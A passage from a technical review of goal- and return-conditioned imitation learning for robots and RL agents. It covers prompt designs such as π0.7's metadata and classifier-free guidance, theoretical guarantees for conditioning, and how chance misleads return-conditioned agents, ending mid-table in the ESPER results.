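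Li and Zitnik then tested region sizes and counts that were absent from training. The arm's boxes were at most 0.16 wide in training and up to 0.24 wide in testing. The main baseline, AM-Lag, penalises the agent for entering a box and cannot take a new size as input, so they retrained it for each width. Another baseline, WGCSL, is a goal-reaching method with no way to avoid regions. The table shows the percentage of steps the arm spent inside the box.

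| Box width | Reach-Avoid transformer | AM-Lag, retrained | WGCSL, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 (as in training) | 4.9 | 1.1 | 46.2 |
| 0.18 | 10.7 | 11.0 | 51.3 |
| 0.20 | 16.4 | 25.5 | 58.8 |
| 0.22 | 24.7 | 38.7 | 69.9 |
| 0.24 | 40.9 | 45.7 | 72.9 |

The transformer beat the retrained rivals at every new width and reached its target in at least 97% of episodes. But no user would say that an arm avoids the forbidden box if it spends 41% of its time there. Larger boxes are harder for every method, so WGCSL serves as a rough baseline for that difficulty. The transformer spent 89% less time in the box than WGCSL at the training width and 44% less at 0.24. The steering therefore carried over to larger boxes with about half its strength.

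In a maze test, a model trained with three regions spent 4.5% of its steps inside them, against 6.9% for WGCSL. With seven regions, the model spent 12.7% of its steps inside them and WGCSL 14.5%, so the model's relative advantage shrank from 36% to 12%. AM-Lag, retrained for seven regions, also scored 12.7% but reached the target less often (78% of episodes against 83%). The user can enter any number of regions in the prefix, but how well the network handles them still depends on its training data.

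Li and Zitnik also applied the method to a model of mouse heart development in which 15 genes are either on or off and each action flips one gene. They first ran the agent without any state to avoid, then told it to avoid the intermediate state it had visited most. From one starting point, every run had passed through that state before the change and none did afterwards, but the routes were longer. From another, the agent visited the state less often but did not always avoid it, partly because the gene network responds randomly. From a third, the agent could not avoid the state but spent fewer steps in it. It reached the target in every run.

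### Cross-attention and modulation

In *cross-attention*, one set of tokens supplies the queries and another supplies the keys and values. The goal and the history can then stay in separate streams that meet only at chosen layers. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DAGR*, use this to address a weakness of networks that encode the goal on its own. Such a network represents "A3" by the same vector whether the robot is at C1 or next to the charger, and the policy has to work out what remains to be done. In DAGR, the goal vector $\phi(g)$ supplies the query and the current state supplies the keys and values. A gate controls how much of the result to add:

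$$\phi(g) + \sigma(\alpha) \odot \text{attention}(\phi(g), s)$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a learned vector with entries between 0 and 1. The formula omits normalization layers, which affect whether closing the gate restores the original goal vector.

On OGBench, a benchmark for offline goal-reaching, this raised success on all but one of the navigation tasks that supply the state directly. On manipulation tasks and puzzles, it matched the original encoder or did worse. Lei and colleagues also added a bias that directs attention to places where state and goal differ, and they named the method after this bias. Removing the bias lowered success on navigation by less than four points, and they attribute the improvement mainly to the gated connection. Their agents learn value functions and use no history, so the result is only indirect evidence about sequence models.

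The decoupled Decision Transformer adds its latest return-to-go by *modulation*, or rescaling and shifting, which is a compact way to add a number or a short vector. A list of seven boxes is harder to add this way, because the network must first compress it into a fixed-length vector. Lei and colleagues also note that FiLM, a widely used form of modulation, applies the same change at every position in an image, whereas attention can pick out the part that matters for the goal.

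None of these works compares a prefix, a repeated token, cross-attention and modulation on the same data. The choice mostly depends on the form of the goal. A target that changes at every step, such as return-to-go, has to enter repeatedly or through modulation, whereas a variable-length list fits naturally into a prefix. A model can also combine several of these methods.

### A prompt with seven parts

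π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA): a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model that maps images and an instruction to motor commands. It has about five billion parameters and controls several types of robot. Earlier models in the series received only a short description of the task. The prompt for π0.7 can contain seven kinds of information, shown here with the paper's example of a robot that peels vegetables:

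| Part | Example | Training label | Setting at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | peel vegetables | Human description | The user's instruction |
| Subtask | pick up the peeler | Human description of a segment | From a language policy or a human coach |
| Subgoal images | up to three camera views | Later frames, real or generated | From a separate image model |
| Speed | 8000 | Episode length in steps, rounded to the nearest 500 | 15th percentile of lengths for the task |
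| Quality | 5 | Human score from 1 to 5 | Always 5 |
| Mistake | false | Human label for each segment | Always false |
| Control mode | joint | Type of recorded command | Joint or end-effector |

"Speed" is a duration measured in steps, so a lower number means faster work. At 50 steps per second, 8,000 steps take 160 seconds. Ai and colleagues call speed, quality and mistake *episode metadata*. These labels let them train on failed attempts, clumsy demonstrations and recordings of earlier models, all of which would otherwise teach the robot bad habits.

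"Quality: 5" plays the same role as a high return-to-go, as does $z=1$ in the Reach-Avoid transformer. In each case the log contains good and bad behaviour, a label distinguishes them in hindsight, and the user asks for the good kind. Unlike return-to-go, the quality score covers the whole episode and does not change when the robot drops the peeler, so it lacks the feedback that run-time subtraction provides. Another difference is that every setting in the table occurs in the data. Roughly 15% of recordings are at least as fast as the requested speed, whereas Chen and colleagues asked for several times the best recorded return in some Atari games. The combination of high speed, top quality and no mistakes may still be rare for a difficult task.

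The subgoal images show what each camera should see at the end of the current subtask. They come from a *world model*, here an image generator with 14 billion parameters that receives the current images, the subtask and the metadata. It learns from recordings cut into subtasks, with the last frame of each segment as the target. So that π0.7 can handle subgoals at different distances in time, a quarter of the real subgoal images in its training come from the end of the segment and the rest from a random moment within the next four seconds. Ai and colleagues also add generated images, because an agent trained only on real ones could make mistakes when given the generator's imperfect images.

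At run time, the world model produces new images whenever the subtask changes or four seconds have passed. This takes 1.25 seconds on four processors, while the robot keeps moving. The images helped considerably when π0.7 folded laundry on a type of robot it had no folding recordings for, and when it had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, the reverse of the usual direction in its data. They made little difference on several short tasks without dedicated training data, such as pressing the plunger of a French press.

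The user's goal can therefore pass through three models before the robot moves. A language policy turns "clean the kitchen" into "open the fridge door", the world model turns that instruction into images, and π0.7 turns the images and the text into motor commands. If the world model's images show the wrong door open, the robot can open that door even when it follows its goal correctly.

Published descriptions of other recent systems are less detailed. Google DeepMind (2026) lists text, images and the robot's own joint readings as the inputs to its Gemini Robotics On-Device model. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a common design in which a reasoning model writes a plan and a VLA carries it out. In that design too, the VLA receives its instruction from another model.

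### How the prompt reaches the actions

In π0.7, the current-image tokens can all attend to one another, as can the subgoal-image tokens. The subgoal tokens can also attend to the current images, which helps the network identify what has to change. Text tokens attend only to earlier tokens. The body of the paper places the subgoal images before the text tokens, but the appendix places them after. The order determines which of the two can attend to the other.

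It matters less for the actions, because a smaller transformer, the *action expert*, can attend to the whole prompt. The action expert refines random noise into a sequence of 50 actions over five rounds. The robot executes the first 15 or 25 of these, at most half a second of movement on most of the robots, before switching to a newer sequence. The action expert also uses modulation, but only to indicate the current refinement round.

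Users may not want to fill in all seven parts, so training regularly leaves some out:

- Subgoal images appear in only 25% of examples. With them, predicting the action largely reduces to finding the movement between two pictures, and the model learns this much faster.
- When the images are present, the subtask text is missing 30% of the time.
- All metadata are missing 15% of the time, and each of the three labels has a further 5% chance of being dropped.
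- The control mode is always present.

If these draws are independent, the quality score appears in about 81% of examples (0.85 × 0.95). The model learns to act without the score from the remaining examples, which makes it possible to amplify the score's influence at run time.

### Classifier-free guidance

The method for this is *classifier-free guidance*, the technique that amplifies the target in the Decision Diffuser. π0.7 uses it to exaggerate the difference between its corrections to the draft actions with the full prompt $C$ and with a prompt $C^-$ that lacks the metadata:

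$$\nabla_a \log \pi(a \mid o, C) + \beta\,\big[\nabla_a \log \pi(a \mid o, C) - \nabla_a \log \pi(a \mid o, C^-)\big]$$

Here $o$ stands for the observations, and each gradient $\nabla_a \log \pi$ points towards actions to which the model assigns higher probability. Suppose the correction to one motor command is +0.4 with the metadata and +0.3 without. With $\beta = 1.7$, the guided correction is 0.4 + 1.7 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.57. If both corrections were +0.3, the guided correction would also be +0.3, since the metadata would not affect that command. Ai and colleagues used values of 1.3, 1.7 and 2.2 for $\beta$. In the Decision Diffuser's version of the formula, the equivalent weight is $\omega = 1 + \beta$.

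Bayes' rule shows what the exaggeration favours. Write $m$ for the metadata. The guided corrections point towards high values of

$$\pi(a \mid o, C)\; P(m \mid a, o, C^-)^{\beta}$$

The second factor is the probability that an episode has these metadata, given that the robot takes action $a$. Guidance therefore boosts actions typical of fast, high-quality, faultless episodes. Suppose the delivery robot at B1 goes either up or right on its way to the charger, and adding "quality: 5" raises the probability of "up" from 50% to 80%. The label makes "up" 1.6 times as likely and "right" 0.4 times as likely. With $\beta = 1.3$, the relative weights become $0.8 \times 1.6^{1.3} \approx 1.47$ and $0.2 \times 0.4^{1.3} \approx 0.06$, so the robot goes up about 96% of the time.

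Guidance can only amplify what the network has learned about the label. If the annotators gave high scores to episodes that happened to take place in a tidy kitchen, the score may be only weakly related to the actions, and a larger $\beta$ would not fix that. Ai and colleagues note that guidance could work on any part of the prompt, but they applied it only to the metadata, to improve performance on dexterous tasks.

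### Does the metadata help?

Ai and colleagues trained a version of π0.7 without metadata and compared it with the full model on four tasks: folding T-shirts and shorts, folding a button-up shirt, making espresso and assembling a box. The full model did better on all four, with the largest gaps in successes per hour. The paper presents these results as bar charts without printed values. A version trained with metadata but without recordings from earlier models' test runs also did worse than the full model, so those recordings helped too.

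In a second experiment, Ai and colleagues tested whether labelling poor recordings is better than discarding them. They ranked their human demonstrations of laundry folding by quality and speed, then trained separate models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and all of them, each with and without metadata. Performance kept improving as worse demonstrations were added with metadata, but more data could make the model worse when the metadata was left out. On the simulated robots that Omori and colleagues studied, however, imitating only the best tenth of the data did as well as conditioning on returns. The results may differ because a poor laundry demonstration still contains useful material, such as a good grasp before a bad fold or a recovery from a mistake.

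These experiments show that the labels help the model learn from uneven data. They provide much less evidence about whether a user can set quality or speed to any desired level, because the evaluations always used labels for quality 5, no mistakes and a fast pace. A robot that performs well at "quality: 5" might behave almost the same at "quality: 3", and it might take 6,000 steps when asked for 8,000. Testing this would require requesting a range of levels and comparing each request with the result.

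## What does conditioning on a goal compute, and when is it guaranteed to work?

With unlimited recordings and a network flexible enough to fit them, goal-conditioned imitation has a single best solution, which is to choose each action as often as it occurs in recordings of the same situation with the same goal. We can use this solution to calculate what a goal can make an agent do, which is often less than the user hopes.

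### Reweighting recorded behaviour

Let $\beta(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the behaviour policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, where the state may include the history. Let $P(g \mid s,a)$ be the share of recordings with that state and action that go on to reach goal $g$, and $P(g \mid s)$ the same share over all actions. There are two ways to calculate how often $a$ and $g$ occur together after $s$:

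$$\beta(a \mid s)\,P(g \mid s,a) = P(g \mid s)\,P(a \mid s,g)$$

The last factor is what a perfectly trained network outputs. Solving for it gives Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(a \mid s,g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s,a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues derive this identity for returns in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022), and the same algebra holds for any other goal. The learned policy is the recorded behaviour multiplied by a factor that is above 1 for actions that lead to the goal more often than average and below 1 for actions that lead to it less often.

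Suppose the operators chose action A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and that the goal followed A in 5% of cases and B in 60%.

| Action | Share of the data | Reaches the goal | Product | Share after conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5% | 4.5% | 43% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 6% | 57% |

The products add up to 10.5%, the rate at which the operators reached the goal. The conditioned agent picks B about 57% of the time and reaches the goal in 0.43 × 5% + 0.57 × 60% ≈ 36% of attempts. That is more than three times the operators' rate, but an agent that always chose B would reach the goal 60% of the time. Conditioning reweights recorded behaviour; it does not maximise the chance of reaching the goal. The agent imitates the successful recordings, and 43% of them contain A because the operators chose A so often.

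Taking the most probable action instead of sampling would fix this example, but not every case. If the operators had chosen B only 5% of the time, A would be the most probable action after conditioning, at 61%, although B is twelve times as effective. Classifier-free guidance, with a weight of 1 in π0.7's formula, squares the correction and raises B's probability in the original example from 57% to 94%.

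In longer tasks, $P(g \mid s,a)$ also depends on what the operators did after $a$, so it is low even for an excellent first move if they usually failed to reach $g$ afterward.

### A guaranteed but cautious improvement

When the goal is simply success or failure, exact conditioning never makes the agent less successful than the behaviour policy, even in a random environment. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves this and calculates the size of the gain. It depends on how much the success rate varies between actions, which he calls action-influence:

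$$I(s) = \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } P(g \mid s,a)}{\text{mean of } P(g \mid s,a)}\right)^2$$

The standard deviation and the mean weight each action by how often the operators chose it. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.165 and the mean is 0.105, so $I \approx 2.47$ and the success rate rises by 247%, from 10.5% to 36%. In multi-step tasks, the relative gain from each state is at least $I(s)$.

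The gain can also be tiny. Russo considers two actions with success rates of 49.5% and 50.5%, which the operators choose equally often. Conditioning on success raises the overall rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the gain from always choosing the better action.

Action-influence also equals the χ² divergence between the old and new policies. A developer can therefore estimate the gain without running the robot, by comparing the two policies on the successful recordings. Russo shows that conditioning finds the largest first-order improvement within a limited χ² divergence from the behaviour policy, where the data determine the limit. This divergence penalises shifts towards rare actions especially heavily, which is why conditioning shifts so little towards B.

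The guarantee compares the agent with the behaviour policy as a whole, which may be a poor standard. Suppose one operator pursued the goal and always chose B, while nine others had different aims and always chose A. The first operator succeeded 60% of the time, but an agent trained on the pooled log and conditioned on that goal succeeds only 36% of the time. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) found that existing outcome-conditioned imitation methods do not necessarily improve the policy, and proposed a modification that guarantees improvement under some assumptions.

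Another way to improve performance is to make new recordings with the conditioned agent and condition on success again. In the example, the success rate would rise to 57% after the second round and almost 60% after the third. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that repeated rounds converge to the best policy that uses only actions the first policy sometimes took. In long tasks, however, the paper's worst-case bound on the number of rounds needed can be very large, and standard value-based algorithms have much better guarantees. An offline learner can't make new recordings, so it gets only the first round.

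### A guarantee for near-deterministic environments

An improvement over the data is less than most users want. They want the agent to achieve the return they asked for. The main theorem of Brandfonbrener and colleagues gives conditions under which it does, assuming unlimited data and a perfect fit. An episode has $H$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. The function $f$ gives the target in each state, so $f(s_1)$ is the user's initial request. The theorem makes three assumptions:

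- **Coverage.** From every starting state, a fraction of at least $\alpha$ of the recordings achieve exactly the requested return.
- **Near-determinism.** For each state and action there is a usual reward and a usual next state, and the probability of anything else is at most $\epsilon$.
- **Consistency.** The target falls by exactly the reward received, $f(s') = f(s) - r$, as in the Decision Transformer's run-time loop.

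If $J(\pi_f)$ is the agent's average return, then

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

If nothing is random after the start ($\epsilon = 0$), the right-hand side is zero. The agent then acts optimally if the user requests the best achievable return from each starting state and the log contains that return with positive probability. The starting state can still be random.

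The delivery robot shows why the exact case works. Take the history as the state, and let the robot start at B1 with a target of 7. Of the thirty recordings from B1, twenty go up, and half of those return 7. The probability of going up is therefore

$$\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1/2}{1/3} = 1$$

After this move, the target becomes 8, and half of the recordings that went from B1 to B2 achieve it. This 1/2 is the denominator of the next correction, and it cancels the 1/2 in the numerator of the first. The same happens at every later step. For a whole sequence of actions, what remains is

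$$\frac{\text{probability of the sequence under } \beta}{P(\text{target} \mid s_1)}$$

if the sequence has exactly the requested return, and zero otherwise. The robot thus repeats the recorded trips with a return of 7, as often as they occur among all recordings with that return. In a deterministic world, the same actions produce the same return. The argument works for low requests as well as high ones, and it relies on the subtraction, because otherwise neighbouring terms would refer to different returns and not cancel.

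Chance can lower the agent's return in two ways. First, something unusual may happen during the episode. This has probability at most $\epsilon H$ and lowers the return by at most $H$, so it contributes at most $\epsilon H^2$ to the expected loss. Second, the agent may choose actions that wouldn't normally produce the requested return, because some of the recordings it imitates reached that return by luck. If only a fraction $\alpha$ of recordings have the requested return, rare events can account for up to about $\epsilon/\alpha$ of them. The cancellation is then off by at most $\epsilon(1/\alpha + 1)$ per step. Over $H$ steps, with a loss of at most $H$ each time, this adds at most $\epsilon(1/\alpha + 1)H^2$. Adding the two losses gives the bound.

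Comparing the agent with the optimal policy adds another $\epsilon H^2$ to the bound, so for a suitable target the agent falls short of optimal by at most $\epsilon(1/\alpha + 3)H^2$. These bounds are demanding in long episodes. With 1,000 steps and $\alpha = 0.1$, the theorem guarantees nothing useful unless surprises occur in fewer than one step in 12,000. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use one-step examples to show that the dependence on $\epsilon/\alpha$ is unavoidable, but such examples can't show whether the factor $H^2$ is necessary, so it may be too pessimistic.

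In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) extend the result to repeated training. They prove that the agent behaves almost optimally if the environment is close enough to deterministic. Adding a little noise to a deterministic environment changes the goal-reaching rate only a little. In some environments that are already random, however, an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities can make the rate jump. Their analysis covers both state and return goals, but assumes a finite environment and ignores errors from limited data and imperfect networks.

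### How many recordings are enough?

A real log is finite, so the network only approximates the ideal policy. Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the resulting loss of return by

$$\frac{C}{\alpha}\,H^2\sqrt{2L}$$

where $L$ is the average divergence between the network's action probabilities and the ideal ones. $C$ limits how much more often the ideal policy visits any state than the recordings do. Here $\alpha$ has to limit coverage in every state, not only at the start. If the network can represent the ideal policy, the bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of recordings, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data.

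Under Russo's simpler bound for yes-or-no goals in a deterministic environment, the agent's success rate differs from the ideal by at most $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$, where $\Delta$ is the excess training loss per successful episode. With an excess of 0.02, the success rate is within 10 percentage points of the ideal, regardless of episode length.

The more serious problem is that $\alpha$ itself can be tiny. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a deterministic task in which the first move leads to a rich branch or a poor one. A collecting move earns 1 point on the rich branch and half a point on the poor one. In the recordings, the behaviour policy makes this move 10% of the time on the rich branch and 50% on the poor one.

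To earn $k$ points on the rich branch, an episode needs $k$ collecting moves, which has a probability proportional to $0.1^k$. On the poor branch it needs $2k$ collecting moves, which has a probability proportional to $0.5^{2k} = 0.25^k$. Requesting 5 points therefore favours the poor branch by a factor of almost 100. Only a request above $H/2$ reliably selects the rich branch, because the poor branch can't yield that much. Recordings with such a return have a probability of at most $10^{-H/2}$, so the number of recordings needed grows like $10^{H/2}$, which is ten billion for a twenty-step episode.

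Dynamic programming, which includes temporal-difference learning, avoids this problem because it only needs the data to cover single transitions. Once the log includes a collecting move on the rich branch that earns 1 point and can be repeated, a value function can add up the rewards from twenty such moves, although no recording contains all twenty. Dynamic programming also doesn't require the environment to be nearly deterministic or the right target to be known in advance.

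But its guarantees require that the value network can represent the values of the policies under consideration and the result of every update to them, which is harder to check than whether a network can imitate. For a practical version of the algorithm, the known bound shrinks only with the fifth root of the number of recordings. Filtered imitation has essentially the same guarantees as return conditioning, including the dependence on rare good recordings, which fits the near tie that Omori and colleagues found between the two.

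Brandfonbrener and colleagues also demonstrated the coverage problem with trained networks. In their simulation, a point moves around a plane with a goal region in the centre, and the recordings are random walks that drift towards the top right. When the reward increased gradually towards the goal, return-conditioned networks performed well, though not as well as the value-based method IQL. When each step in the goal earned 1 point but each step in a surrounding ring lost 1 point, the networks did not achieve positive returns. A random walk that reaches the goal usually spends more time in the ring than in the goal, so hardly any recordings have a positive total. The choice of reward can therefore determine whether a goal has coverage, even when the recorded movements are equally informative.

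### Requests with no recordings

If the user requests a return of 12 from B1, then $P(g \mid s)$ is zero, and so is $P(g \mid s,a)$ for every recorded action. The correction is 0/0, so the ideal policy is undefined. The robot's behaviour then depends on how the network generalises from other requests, and none of the guarantees above applies.

If an action is missing from the data in state $s$, so that $\beta(a \mid s) = 0$, Bayes' rule gives it zero probability for every goal that occurs in the data. With exact conditioning, a robot at B2 would therefore never enter B3, whichever recorded destination the user chose. A robot controlled by a real network can still enter B3 by mistake, much as the imitator erred by averaging left and right turns.

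Most useful goals are continuous, and the probability of any exact value, such as a position to the last decimal, is zero. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces probabilities with densities, which measure how closely the recordings cluster around a value. The identity keeps its form and fails only where the density is zero or undefined. The paper assumes that the density changes little between neighbouring returns, so that recordings near the requested value are informative. Under this and several other assumptions, the difference between the requested and actual return consists mainly of a small bias and a random error that shrinks in proportion to $H^2/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ recordings. The result also holds when the user specifies a total safety cost alongside the reward.

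Generalisation can sometimes fill such a gap, as in the example of hitting a ball harder to make it go faster. But in two maze tests by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, asking for a return that no recording from the start had achieved made little difference. In the first maze, imitating the usual behaviour took the agent to a place from which other recordings reached the goal, and a small network that did not receive the history succeeded. It failed when they added recordings that led the other way. They concluded that the network had defaulted to the recorded behaviour in both cases. The Decision Transformer, which also receives the history, failed even in the first maze.

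### A better target at every step

The subtraction makes the guarantee possible, but it also limits the agent to recordings that match the first request. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) drops the subtraction. At every step, its method estimates the highest return-to-go that any recording achieved from the current state and uses that estimate as the target.

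Suppose the delivery robot starts at A1 and its network receives only the current square. All ten recordings from A1 go to the shelf and have a return of 0. If the first target is 0, the robot moves up to A2 for a reward of −1, which raises the target to 1 and leads it to the shelf. But the recorded trips to the charger achieved a return-to-go of 9 from A2. If the robot switches to a target of 9 there, it moves up to A3 and finishes with a return of −1 + 9 = 8, more than any recording from A1.

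Liu and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment this policy is at least as good as one with a consistent target from the log. The error from finite data still shrinks with the fourth root of the number of recordings. The best return-to-go must also be reasonably common in each state where the policy uses it.

A single lookup can still choose the wrong first move. Add a recorded trip from A1 that goes right and reaches the charger through B1, B2 and A2, for a return of 6. The highest recorded return from A1 is now 6, so the robot goes right and misses the shorter route. Liu and colleagues address this by relabelling the recordings before training. Working backwards through each one, they replace the return-to-go at step $h$ by

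$$\tilde g_h = \max\{\, r_h + f^\star(s_{h+1}),\; r_h + \tilde g_{h+1} \,\}$$

where $f^\star(s_{h+1})$ is the highest return-to-go found so far from the next state. The recorded move from A1 to A2 now has the label −1 + 9 = 8, so the robot goes up. After $H-1$ passes through the data, the method finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions, again in a deterministic environment. Liu and colleagues distinguish this from dynamic programming because each pass uses values already available from the previous one. In practice the two are close: the new label is a reward plus the best known return from the next state, and it passes information between trajectories.

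When states rarely repeat exactly, a second network has to estimate the highest return-to-go. Liu and colleagues train it to predict a high quantile of the recorded returns. If 10% of the relevant recordings are good, the quantile must be above 0.9 for the prediction to match a good one. In their simulated maze, 0.95 worked and 0.85 failed. When only 1% of the recordings were good, they had to raise the quantile to 0.99.

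They tested single-step lookup on the D4RL robots and on AntMaze. The first results column is an average over nine walking, running and hopping datasets, and the second is for a medium-sized maze with varied recordings.

| Method | Robots | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, best of three fixed targets | 58.2 | 0.2 |
| Small network with lookup | 66.9 | 0.5 |
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 | 0 |
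| Decision Transformer with lookup | 76.4 | 3.4 |
| Lookup plus a value function | 85.0 | 48.4 |
| QT, an earlier transformer with a value function | 89.8 | 59.3 |

The lookup helped the small network considerably on the robots, partly because it removed the need to guess a good target. It barely helped in the maze, where adding a value function made by far the largest difference. The theorem guarantees an improvement over consistent targets, which can be a very low standard.

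The lookup also prevents the user from choosing the return. The robot always pursues the highest recorded return, so a request for 1 can no longer send it to the shelf. In an environment with chance, that return may come from a lucky episode that the same actions would rarely repeat. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their target policy can then be arbitrarily poor and leave this as an open problem.

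## Why can asking for a good outcome produce bad actions when chance is involved?

A high return in a recording can come from a good decision or a lucky one. Goal-conditioned imitation treats both as examples of how to earn that return, so an agent can copy a choice that succeeded only by luck and fail to get the same result.

### A gamble that sometimes pays

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates this with a one-step task. A safe action always returns 1. A gamble also returns 1 half the time, but it loses so much otherwise that its average return is −2.5. A worse gamble averages −5 and never returns exactly 1. The recorded data come from a policy that picks each of the three actions with equal probability, and the user asks for a return of 1.

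| Action | Share of the data | Pays exactly 1 | Product | Share after conditioning | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/3 | always | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Gamble | 1/3 | half the time | 1/6 | 1/3 | −2.5 |
| Worse gamble | 1/3 | never | 0 | 0 | −5 |

The agent's average return is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17, although it could earn 1 every time. More data doesn't help, because it only makes the network's estimate of that one-third more precise.

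This is consistent with Russo's proof that conditioning on success never makes an agent less successful, because success here means earning exactly 1. The agent does so in five-sixths of its episodes, compared with half for the policy that generated the data. In the remaining sixth it loses 6 on average, which outweighs the gains. The recordings with a return of 1 include no losing gambles, so the agent learns nothing from them about how much a gamble can lose.

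Asking for a higher return can make the problem worse. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between a sure return of 10 and a 1% chance of 100. An agent conditioned on the highest return in the data always takes the gamble, and averages 1. Classifier-free guidance can't correct this, since it favours actions that are more likely to produce the requested return, and only the gamble can produce 100. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes this tendency to gamble as a limitation of the Decision Transformer.

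### When no target works

One remedy is to lower the target. In Yang's example, a request for 10 produces the safe action. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use one-step examples to show the limits of this remedy. Their examples include a small probability $\epsilon$, set to 10% here.

Suppose an agent has only one available action, which gives a reward of 1 with 10% probability and 0 otherwise. A user who asks for a reward of 1 gets 0.1 on average. The agent had no better action to take, so missing the target does not always mean the agent made a bad decision.

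Now suppose the agent can choose between a sure 0.9 and a gamble that gives 1 with a 10% chance and 0 otherwise, and the operators chose each half the time. Only the gamble can produce 1, so a request for 1 leads the agent to gamble, which averages 0.1. The user can fix this by requesting 0.9 instead, because only the safe action produces that outcome.

In a third task, a good action gives a return of 1 with a probability of 90% and a bad one with a probability of 10%, and both give 0 otherwise. The operators chose the good action only 10% of the time, so 9% of all recordings combine the good action with a return of 1, and another 9% combine the bad action with the same return. An agent given a target return of 1 therefore picks each action half the time and averages 0.5, although always picking the good action would average 0.9. The only other return in the log is 0, and a target of 0 leads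 to the bad action almost 99% of the time, so no target raises the agent's average above 0.5.

Shrinking $\epsilon$ doesn't help in the third task. When $\epsilon$ is 1%, the environment is almost deterministic, but the operators also choose the good action only 1% of the time, so wins from luck remain as common in the log as wins from the good action. This is why the guarantee for near-deterministic environments includes the ratio $\epsilon/\alpha$, which compares how often luck occurs with how often the requested return does.

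### Which goals can an agent reliably achieve?

Paster and colleagues call a goal *consistently achievable* if the trained agent achieves it in every episode. Their main theorem assumes unlimited data, a perfect fit and an agent that remembers the whole episode. A goal $z$ that occurs in the data is then consistently achievable if and only if, at every step,

$$P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}) = P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}, z)$$

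Given the history and the latest action, learning that the episode achieved $z$ must add no information about the next state.

The proof uses the fact that a trajectory's probability is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. Training makes the agent's action probabilities equal to those in the recordings that achieved $z$. If the transition probabilities also match, the agent produces the same trajectories as those recordings, equally often, so it always achieves $z$. If they don't match, some transitions were more common in those recordings than they are in the world, so the agent sometimes fails to achieve $z$. In the gambling task, a return of 1 fails the test because the gamble wins half the time in the full log but every time in the recordings with that return.

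A goal state can fail in the same way. If the floor at B1 is wet, the delivery robot might slide left into A1 on 10% of its attempts to move up, whereas a move left always takes it to A1. Suppose a log contains 100 moves from B1, in which operators steered the robot up 90 times and left 10 times. Hindsight relabelling then produces 19 demonstrations of reaching A1 in one move: 10 moves left and 9 accidental slides. A robot trained on these demonstrations and given A1 as its goal tries to move up 47% of the time and reaches A1 in only 57% of attempts.

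A goal set in advance does not change how the world responds, so it can't affect whether the robot slips. Relabelling seemed valid for that reason, but in hindsight the slip determines the label, so the label carries information about the slip.

The theorem requires the agent to have memory, which an early draft of the paper overlooked until Yang and colleagues found a counterexample. Suppose an agent chooses between two buttons twice, and the goal is to press the same button both times. Although nothing here is random, an agent without memory fails half the time because it doesn't know which button it pressed first. Paster and colleagues report that memoryless agents still work well in practice.

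### Labelling behaviour with its average result

The theorem suggests replacing the return with a goal that depends on how the agent behaves but not on its luck. In the gambling task, the average payoff of each action is such a goal. The gamble that loses on average then has the label −2.5 whether it won or lost on a given try, and a request for 1 matches only the safe action.

Longer tasks require a way to decide which trajectories show the same behaviour. Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, works in three phases:

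1. **Group the trajectories.** One network assigns recordings to groups. A second predicts each action from the state and the group, and a third predicts the next state from the history, the action and the group.
2. **Average the returns.** Another network predicts the average return of each group, and this average replaces the recorded return as the label.
3. **Train the policy.** An ordinary return-conditioned policy learns from the new labels.

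The first phase is the difficult one. The network that assigns the group $I$ minimises

$$-\beta_{\text{act}} \log p(a_t \mid s_t, I) + \beta_{\text{adv}} \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_t, a_t, I)$$

where $\beta_{\text{act}}$ and $\beta_{\text{adv}}$ set the weight of each term. The first term rewards groups that make the actions easy to predict. The second penalises groups that help to predict the next state, which would mean that they contain information about luck. Meanwhile, the third network trains to predict the next state as well as it can. Without the first term, the grouping network could put every trajectory in a single group, which reveals nothing about luck but nothing about behaviour either.

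Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on the gambling task and two games. In their version of Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except for a 20% chance of failing to block the rightmost column. Half the data come from a strong player and half from a player who only drops pieces into that column, hoping for a mistake. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. In the sliding puzzle 2048, new tiles appear at random, and the agent earns 1 if it builds a tile with the number 128. The value-based baseline is Conservative Q-Learning, which keeps its value estimates low to avoid overrating actions outside the data. The two conditioned methods use a simple feed-forward network as the policy. The table shows average returns at the best target for each method. The highest possible average is 1 on each task.

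| Task | Return conditioning | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
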